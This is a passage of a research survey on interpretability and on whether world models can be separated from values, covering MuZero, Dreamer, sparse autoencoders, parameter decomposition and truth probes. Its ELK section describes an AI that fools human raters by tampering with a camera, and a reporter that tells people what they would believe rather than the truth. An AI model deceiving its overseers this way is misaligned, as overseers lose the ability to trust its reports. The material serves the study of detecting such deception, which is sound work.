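*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the chess network Leela favoured the right move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted towards cautious play. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers edited one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The paper does not identify how the network implements this caution. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's value function rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. The researchers obtained those ratings by running the network on each resulting position, so the ratings do not show that this comparison was available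 to the network when it chose.

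## MuZero and Dreamer: a built-in model can still be shaped by value

The Sokoban network had no separate module for a world model, and its predictions, plan and preferences ended up in the same activations. Other agents have a built-in world model, a module with its own weights that the rest of the agent uses. The model's location is therefore known, but its contents may still depend on the rewards the agent received. Two well-known designs, MuZero and Dreamer, differ in how much they let reward shape the model.

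### What MuZero's model learns to predict

AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, looks ahead using the rules of the game, which its designers supplied. In its successor MuZero, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations, such as pictures of the screen, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
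- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

h produces a state representation, g is a transition model that also predicts reward, and f contains the policy and value function. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible action sequences. It applies g repeatedly to follow each sequence, and uses f to choose which actions to try and to estimate how good the resulting states are.

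In training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first position and feeds the actions that followed into g for five steps. At each step, it compares its predictions with what happened. The loss for a stretch beginning at time t is

L = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖².

Here *u* is the reward received and π is the search's distribution over moves. The value target *z* is the final result in board games; in Atari games, it is the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

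MuZero's loss has no term comparing the hidden state with the next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. Training adjusts all three functions together, so an error in the predicted value changes the weights of g and h as well as those of f. The transition model is a separate module, but it learns only what helps to predict rewards, values and the agent's own moves.

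### Two rooms and a lamp

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model like this can leave out. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, which scores a state by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)].

From state *s*, the agent follows policy π for one step, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. The Bellman update of a function *v* at *s* is the expected value of *r* + γ*v*(*s′*), where *v*(*s′*) is the new state's score and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, typically value functions, if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets.

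Suppose the hospital robot is in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a red lamp, and the right door leads to an otherwise identical room with a blue lamp. In both rooms, a nurse takes the parcel whatever the robot does, and the robot earns 10 points. A merged model ignores the lamps and predicts that each door leads to either room with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the true model and the merged model both give each door a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

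Now the hospital changes the task, and only the room with the blue lamp accepts parcels.

| | Left door (red lamp) | Right door (blue lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| Old task, true model | 9 | 9 |
| Old task, merged model | 9 | 9 |
| New task, true model | 0 | 9 |
| New task, merged model | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With the merged model, the robot has no basis for choosing the right door, even if the engineers give it the correct new value for each room. Replacing the value function cannot fix this because the fault is in the predictions.

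The new task adds a function for which the two models disagree. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model is left. Many functions may be needed. A transition model for a building with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free probabilities. By their formula, matching the true updates for four independent policies and ten independent functions could still leave as many as 36,000 of these undetermined. The bound reaches zero only with 100 functions, one for each state.

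A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that a model give the correct value function for each policy. It proves that such a model can assign any behaviour to features that never affect value, such as the background of an image, and that the best policy according to the model is also the best one in the real environment. The robot's model can therefore leave out the lamp without making the robot's best policy any worse, as long as its rewards stay the same. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard.

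The theory allows MuZero to leave the lamp out of its model but does not imply that it will. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version of MuZero that also learned to reconstruct observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but its behaviour was not qualitatively different. This would be expected if the missing details did not matter for the original task. A test of the lamp example would have to change the task after training.

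MuZero's model and value function are separate modules, but the training objective helps determine what the model contains.

### Planning without the old policy

MuZero's model should at least be accurate about rewards, since it trains on them. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents for each of the first two and 20 for Breakout. They fed action sequences into the learned models and compared the predicted discounted rewards with those the real environment would give.

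The error for the agent's own policy was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the length used in training. The models did worse on other behaviour. When the researchers tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, the error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model predicts the wrong rewards for it.

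MuZero's search normally favours actions that its policy gives a high probability. To test the model without this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value function's estimates with random continuations inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

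With the policy's guidance restored, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but again much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout, it did not improve on the policy. The guidance seems to keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. The researchers checked this in Cart Pole, where the model's prediction errors were smaller in the guided search than in the unguided one.

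This is close to a test of Ruthenis's suggestion to keep an AI's world model and discard the rest. The policy had been compensating for the model's weaknesses, so removing the policy exposed them. The test was hard in some respects, since it allowed continuations of up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander and the model had trained on ten. But keeping the original rewards made it easier, since a new policy might have different ones.

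Some of these errors come from the data rather than from training on value. The agents collected their own data, and any model trained on it would be less accurate about actions the agents rarely took, just as the taxi networks trained on efficient routes learned little about the other streets. He and colleagues did not use the same data to train a model that reconstructs observations, so they cannot tell how much each cause contributes. They suspect that such a model would generalise better when data are scarce.

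MuZero's model was much better in Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for about ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training, it played as well as AlphaZero did with the true rules. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. A policy and a value function also guided the search in Go, so this result does not show how the model would perform on its own.

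### Which gradients reach Dreamer's model

Dreamer learns to predict what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third version, DreamerV3, outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. The paper also reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

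Dreamer's hidden state combines a memory that the network updates at every step with a set of discrete variables that it samples at random, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the model learns to predict the reward, whether the episode continues and the next hidden state, given the current hidden state and the agent's actions. A decoder also learns to reconstruct the picture from the hidden state. Two other networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward, then learn from sequences that the model generates.

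Training Dreamer to reconstruct images encourages it to represent the lamp, because the decoder cannot draw the lamp's colour unless the model's hidden state includes it. After the change of task, the engineers should therefore be able to replace the reward predictor, the actor and the critic while keeping the rest of the model. However, a small lamp takes up few pixels and contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the model may still fail to represent it.

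A *gradient* shows how to change each weight to reduce a loss, so tracing the gradients shows which objectives could have shaped the model. In the first version of Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), the actor's gradient runs backwards from the imagined rewards through the model's predictions to the actions. *Dream and Search to Control* (2020) notes that Dreamer freezes the model during this stage, so the gradient passes through the model without changing its weights. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, states that the gradients from the actor and the critic do not affect the model's representations.

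| Source of the gradient | Changes MuZero's model | Changes DreamerV2's model |
|---|---|---|
| reconstructing observations | not used | yes |
| predicting reward | yes | yes |
| estimating value | yes | no |
| choosing actions | yes | no |

In DreamerV3, the third version, value can again shape the model's representation. The documentation of the machine-learning library PyTorch describes a critic loss for DreamerV3 that uses recorded experience and can train the representation. That implementation blocks the loss's gradient from reaching the representation by default, and users have to change a setting to let it through. Two agents called DreamerV3 may therefore differ in whether value shaped their representations.

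Reward still influences the world model when the critic's gradient is blocked. The reward predictor still trains the hidden state, and designers can give its loss more or less weight relative to reconstruction. *HarmonyDream* reports that a version of Dreamer whose model learned only from rewards was inefficient, and proposes adjusting the balance automatically during training. In ordinary online training, the actor also collects the data, so even without a gradient from the actor, the model may still predict poorly in places the actor avoids. Avoiding both influences would require training a system only to predict, on data that no reward-seeking agent had collected.

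People can sometimes use such a model without its actor. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer 4, a later version, and its project page shows a person carrying out a wide range of Minecraft tasks inside the learned model. The person chose the actions, so the model can evidently respond to a policy other than its own actor's. But the demonstration doesn't measure how quickly errors grow when the player does something unusual.

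### Inside two learned simulators

IRIS and DIAMOND also train their agents inside a learned simulator. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced IRIS, which converts each picture into a few discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next picture by removing noise. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the policy in IRIS takes pictures as input. The policy is therefore unusually well separated from the model, because it never receives the simulator's hidden state.

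*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed both simulators for the state of the game in Breakout and Pong, using 10,000 frames from each game. The true positions came from the game's memory. The table gives R² for Breakout at the best layer. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
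|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for the paddle and the game score are uninformative, because a linear probe can read both directly from the pixels. By Li and colleagues' standard, only the ball's position counts as learned. Even there, IRIS's transformer adds little, raising the score for the ball's horizontal position to 0.85 from the 0.83 already reached by the part that converts single frames into tokens. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly tracks change over time, which a probe on single frames cannot detect. Both simulators track the ball better in Pong, where linear probes reach 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

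In Breakout, the player's survival depends on the ball, yet the ball was the hardest of these quantities to read, possibly because it is so small that getting it wrong adds little to the training loss of a simulator trained on pictures. If so, training on observations also biases a model, towards whatever takes up more of the screen.

DIAMOND also shows how much the choice of layer and probe can matter. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91. A researcher who tried only the linear probe there would have concluded that the layer didn't encode the position.

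To test whether IRIS uses these representations, Zhang shifted the activations in a middle layer of its transformer along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses the representations, but the evidence is weak. Larger shifts in almost any direction might change the predictions more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also measures only how much the predicted tokens changed. The evidence from Othello-GPT is stronger because editing its activations changed its predictions to the moves that were legal on the edited board. An equivalent test here would edit the ball's position and check that the simulator draws the ball in the new place and makes it bounce from there.

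### One interface for many world models

Researchers who want to compare such systems usually have to rewrite their tools for each design. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents software that treats them all alike. Every model must supply four operations: encode an observation, advance the state, produce an initial state and sample a hidden state. Everything else is optional, and the software records what each design includes.

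| Design | Reconstructs observations | Predicts reward | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IRIS | yes | yes | no | no |
| TD-MPC2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Decision Transformer | no | no | yes | no |
| I-JEPA | no | no | no | no |

IRIS has no actor in this table because its actor is outside the simulator. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so researchers cannot view its predictions as images and need probes instead. I-JEPA, which learns to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, has nothing that ranks outcomes.

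The table lists which parts engineers could detach, but not what shaped the states those parts take as input. The software describes each model with seven yes-or-no entries, none of which records whether gradients from the critic reached the hidden state. The two variants of DreamerV3, with that gradient blocked or allowed, would have identical descriptions. The shared interface should make it easier to run the same probes and edits on both and compare the results. So far, Challagundla and colleagues have analysed only I-JEPA in depth, and their comparisons across designs are still in progress.

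## Taking apart representations that share neurons

In MuZero and Dreamer, engineers know which weights make up the world model because they assigned them that role. Nobody can identify such a block in a language model. A component with one function may span several layers and many neurons that also serve unrelated functions. The taxi network's representations of intersections overlapped and interfered in this way, and researchers could find them only because they had the street map. Researchers have no such reference for most of what a language model has learned, so they use methods that search for components automatically.

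### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is its dictionary, and each entry is a *latent*. If x stands for the activations at one layer, the SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here f contains one number per latent, σ sets most of them to zero, and each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. Training minimises

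‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which grows with the number or total strength of the active latents. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but worse reconstructions. Researchers then collect the texts on which each latent is active and use them to label it, for instance as "Albert Einstein" or "rugby".

The method suits networks with superposition, which use only a few of their features at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features, as some researchers had hoped. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts.

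The sparsity penalty is itself a reason for doubt, because it can favour latents that combine features the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions, and the input is a blue square. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two of them at strength 1. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, it comes to 2λ. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, needs only "blue square" at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with nine combinations. The same effect could do more harm in the hospital robot. If "pharmacy" and "current destination" are often active together, the penalty favours a single latent for the pharmacy as a destination, which merges part of the map with the goal.

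Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Other latents duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so adding them made its reconstruction worse, and they had to replace existing latents instead.

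To test whether latents can be divided further, the researchers trained a second SAE on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke the "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Another language model, given descriptions of the parts, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. But the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts missed much of what the latents encode.

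Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right list, and advise choosing a size to suit the task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes instability across seeds among the method's known problems, meaning the features can change with the random numbers that start the training.

Even a perfect list of latents would not show whether the robot's "pharmacy" latent is a belief, a rule or a goal. Its label comes from the inputs that activate it, but its role depends on what later layers do with it. The SAE's loss measures only how well it reproduces the activations at its own layer. The forum essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* quotes Lewis Smith's related worry that researchers are cataloguing features without learning what the features do. Smith suggests that the computation may be more fundamental,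 and that some features may be only by-products of it.

### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* starts from the computation, by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. The largest demonstration so far comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, where Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

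W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece responds to one direction, v_c, in the incoming activations and writes along one direction, u_c, in the outgoing ones. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can act on features in superposition.

Any matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. It trains a second network to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each word of each text. Training pushes these numbers down, so that few pieces are important at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when each piece is scaled by any factor between its g and 1. Pieces with g near 0 can therefore be kept, shrunk or removed in any combination, but a piece with g near 1 has to stay.

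That last condition is the most important. Suppose that for some sentence one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tested only that case would call both unimportant. Removing either alone shifts the score by 5, so under this condition both count as important. The condition also rules out a decomposition that has one piece per training text and reproduces the right outputs like a lookup table, because switching on many of those pieces at once would make the output wrong. Braun and colleagues cannot try every combination, so they try random ones and also search for the most damaging ones.

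The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces across 24 matrices, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for any one word. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, whereas the equivalent dictionaries of features kept growing when allowed more features. At least on this model, parameter decomposition avoids one of the faults that Leask and colleagues found in SAEs.

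How faithful the pieces are depends on which ones are kept. The last column below gives the fraction of its original training that the model needed to predict text as well as it does with only those pieces.

| What remains | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| important pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
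| only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The error rises by only about a tenth, but small improvements late in training take a lot of compute, and the last column shows how much the selected pieces leave out. The deliberate search for damaging combinations gave worse results. The KL divergence between the new output and the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. So removing certain sets of supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output drastically. Braun and colleagues do not think complete robustness is the right aim, because a deliberate search can always add up stray interference from unused parts, but they want more robustness than their method has now.

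### Functions without a fixed address

Attention heads show why it helps to look for pieces that don't match the network's built-in divisions. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous word, and researchers usually treat that head as the unit responsible. In Goodfire's model, two pieces spread across several heads in the same layer do this job. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing any other piece of the same kind did not. Deleting the best-known head would have removed part of this function and part of several others.

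The researchers also traced which pieces produce a particular word. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Two pathways contribute most. One carries a signal for femaleness forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours words like "her". Six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does.

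Those six pieces are not the mechanism, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when the researchers restored the worst combination of the other pieces. A network of 150 pieces kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of test. Many of the additional pieces presumably suppress other words. Braun and colleagues think much published work on such subnetworks has the same fault, because it tests the chosen parts only with everything else switched off.

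The first pathway could encode a fact about the princess, or it could equally be a local rule that leads from female nouns to "her". The second looks more like a rule of grammar. One could test the first by reversing the femaleness signal at "princess" and letting the model continue the story. If every later reference to her changed, the signal would belong to a representation of the character. If only the next pronoun changed, it would look like a heuristic.

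The pieces can also be edited by hand. The researchers found one that is active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that, without retraining, the model predicts an "o" for the mouth, which makes a surprised face. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the edit's side effects are similarly low to those of fine-tuning but acknowledges a gap in performance. The full paper reports that conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples beat the edit both on nearby text and on text in general, while fine-tuning on 10 examples beat it only on nearby text. Braun and colleagues say they picked this example because the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

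The model's small size is a serious limitation for separating a world model from values. A 67-million-parameter text predictor can close brackets and choose pronouns, but there is little reason to expect it to contain a developed ranking of outcomes. The method may scale, but so far it has not been tested on a model likely to contain a value-like component.

### Two skulls with different insides

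Decomposition can recover orderly parts only if training produced them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that training often fails to produce them. They compare two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can also view each neuron's activity as a picture.

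The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing, from 15 at a time, the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered the networks that generated the pictures. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second skull by taking the same architecture, giving it random weights and training it to reproduce the first skull's pixels. They used gradient descent, the usual method, which makes small corrections to the weights.

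The two networks' pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, hardly any neuron is symmetric before the output layer, and many show fine patterns that don't resemble a skull. Changing one weight in the bred network may open the mouth or close an eye, while doing so in the trained network smears the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly from the site, whose trained copy contains patterns unrelated to the insect's shape.

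Kumar and colleagues call the second kind a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in several places, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. They suspect that the order of learning matters, since the images that the skull evolved from were symmetric long before they looked like faces, whereas gradient descent was trained on the finished picture from the start.

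The researchers anticipated the objection that the trained network might be orderly along directions other than its neurons, so they examined the activations along their main directions of variation. They also altered the weights in random directions, a test that does not favour any choice of axes. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results answer the simple version of the objection, but a more elaborate decomposition might still find an orderly description.

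Learning a single picture is also an unusual task, because the network never has to draw a second skull and so isn't rewarded for using symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they didn't test this. They also can't say how much of the result is due to human breeders and how much to NEAT, which starts with tiny networks and adds to them. One hint comes from earlier work, in which NEAT produced more bloated networks when it had to aim for a given picture.

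Later work suggests that gradient descent is only part of the explanation. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Many of its inner patterns came out symmetric, though it never became as orderly as the original. They also took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, cutting it from 5,477 weights to 343, and order appeared there too. Three standard ways of pruning to the same size produced none by their measure. The number of layers also had to be about right for each picture. Their measure is the share of weights they could disturb while an image-recognising model still classified the picture as a skull. It captures robustness, which is related to order but not identical to it.

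Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of Kumar's co-authors, tested how this difference affects later learning in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They first used the function y = |x|, a V centred on zero, and built a network by hand in which one weight sets the slope of both arms. They repeatedly trained networks on the right arm only, towards a different slope and back again, then checked the left arm. The hand-built networks forgot much less than ordinary trained ones, and Picbreeder networks had the same advantage with pictures. Training fresh networks to copy the orderly representations also reduced forgetting, so the representation itself probably matters. But the advantage depended on gentle changes, and too large a jump in slope broke the hand-built network's symmetry.

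Entanglement, rather than fracture, is why training on the right arm can damage the left. A network that used entirely separate weights for the two arms would be fractured, but training on the right arm would never damage the left. Similarly, if a robot had ten separate copies of its map, its engineers would have ten copies to find, but they could still remove its ranking of destinations without damaging the map. If the map and the ranking were entangled, finding every piece would not be enough to remove the ranking safely.

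### Whether there is anything but heuristics

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defends a version of a more radical view, that networks contain only local rules. It proposes that networks generalise by combining these rules in new ways. It also quotes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who expected the heuristics of agents trained by reinforcement learning to become more general as the agents became more powerful. He thought such systems still "won't decompose naturally into an objective function, a world model, and search". If he is right, researchers could not extract a separate world model from these systems or replace their goal.

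The best-known support comes from a 2024 study of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, language models good at arithmetic often rely on a collection of rules instead of one general procedure, and some of these rules apply only within a certain range of numbers. Kumar and colleagues also cite an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule that a number near 40 plus one near 50 comes to about 92.

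Rough rules can give exact answers when they work together. Suppose one rule places the sum of 36 and 59 between 88 and 97, and another gives a sum ending in 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Only 95 fits both. With enough such pairs, a model could add any two-digit numbers without carrying a one. It might then struggle to add in base 9. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which language models did reason worse under unfamiliar conditions like this.

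Some of their other evidence is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got 10 for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence that it uses separate procedures for adding different objects. But they tried each question only three times, and a single shared procedure would make the same mistake if it received a wrong number. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, but that alone doesn't show whether it uses one procedure. They also cite the incoherent street maps drawn from the taxi networks' routes, but one of those networks turned out to hold an accurate map.

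The usual reply is that many heuristics can together implement a world model, as Othello-GPT's rule neurons implement a model of the board. The essay largely accepts this and expects world models and even planning to consist of heuristics. It suggests describing a group of heuristics as a world model when the details don't matter. It also concedes that the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis fits any network if the number of heuristics is unlimited, and that researchers find simple rules partly because those are the easiest to find.

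A bag of heuristics with no limit on its size amounts to a lookup table, which Goodfire's method has to exclude. The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis could be made testable with the same remedy, by requiring that a limited set of rules reproduce the network's behaviour on new inputs, and that any combination of the rules marked as irrelevant to an input can be removed without changing the behaviour on that input. By that standard, nobody has yet reduced even a small language model to heuristics.

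Both sides expect to find more rules, but they disagree about whether the rules share a common state, so finding more won't settle the dispute. To test this for arithmetic, researchers could look for a change in the activations that raises a model's answers to bare sums by ten, then make the same change while the model solves problems about pencils, invoices and train timetables. If those answers also rise by ten, the rules for all these problems use one representation of quantity. If only the answers to bare sums change, the model probably has separate procedures, although it might instead keep several copies of the same quantity. Othello-GPT passed a similar test when researchers edited single discs on its internal board.

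## Language models: what they represent as true and what they say

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and later learns from people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage rewards it for telling the truth where people would write or prefer something else. A model might therefore represent a fact correctly and still state a falsehood. The falsehood would then come from its policy for speaking rather than its world model, so researchers would like to read the world model without relying on what the model says.

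### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI contains a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they rate highly. Some of these actions keep thieves out, but others lose the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks just as good. The predictor presumably had to represent this tampering to predict that the video would look normal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the system to report such facts.

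The obvious method is to train a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. People supply the right answers for scenes they understand. Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four invented scenes.

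| Scene | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody comes | yes | yes | yes |
| a thief carries the diamond past the camera | no | no | no |
| a thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | no | no | no |
| a thief takes it and leaves a picture nobody could detect | no | no | yes |

Only the first three scenes can supply reliable training data, because people label them by watching. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. If the labellers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. More cameras would help, but the researchers don't want to rely on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool them.

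ARC, the research centre that published the report, says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model has the same problem, because it requires a readout from the activations to the floor plan, and people can check that readout only in situations where they already know the floor plan.

### A direction for truth

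The simplest readout for truth is a single direction in the activations. Researchers collect true and false statements, record one layer's activations for each, and subtract the averages:

t = (average for true statements) − (average for false statements).

The dot product of *t* with the activations for a new statement then gives a score for how strongly the model represents the statement as true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) traces the idea to two earlier results. Burns and colleagues found that language models encode the truth even when their outputs are unreliable, and Marks and Tegmark found that they represent truth and falsehood linearly.

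In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed such directions from statements on five topics and tested them on a sixth. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, before its training as an assistant, accuracy ranged from 77% for miscellaneous facts to 97% for classifying animals. Adding or subtracting the direction also changed the model's answers. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means complete confidence in the opposite answer, the effect was between 0.61 and 0.83.

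This is good evidence that one direction works across topics, but that direction may not represent truth. The researchers prompted the model to answer TRUE or FALSE and recorded its activations at the last word of the prompt, just before the answer. At that point the direction could encode either whether the model represents the statement as true or which word it is about to output. Telling these apart requires a model that represents the correct answer but outputs a different one.

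### Alice, Bob and the right answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the models to answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and to follow a particular wrong rule when it mentions Bob. For example, if a question mentions Bob and asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model is trained to answer based on whether the city is in the eastern hemisphere. They used 12 tasks and eight language models, producing 96 quirky models.

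They trained linear probes on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best of the transferred probes scored 0.79. It therefore closed

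(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, or 75% before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89%.

| Probe, trained on Alice's easy questions | Share of gap closed on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| logistic regression, reading both possible answers | 75% |
| difference in averages, reading both possible answers | 72% |
| difference in averages | 69% |
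| logistic regression | 68% |
| contrast-consistent search | 54% |
| contrast-consistent search, trained on everyone's questions | 15% |

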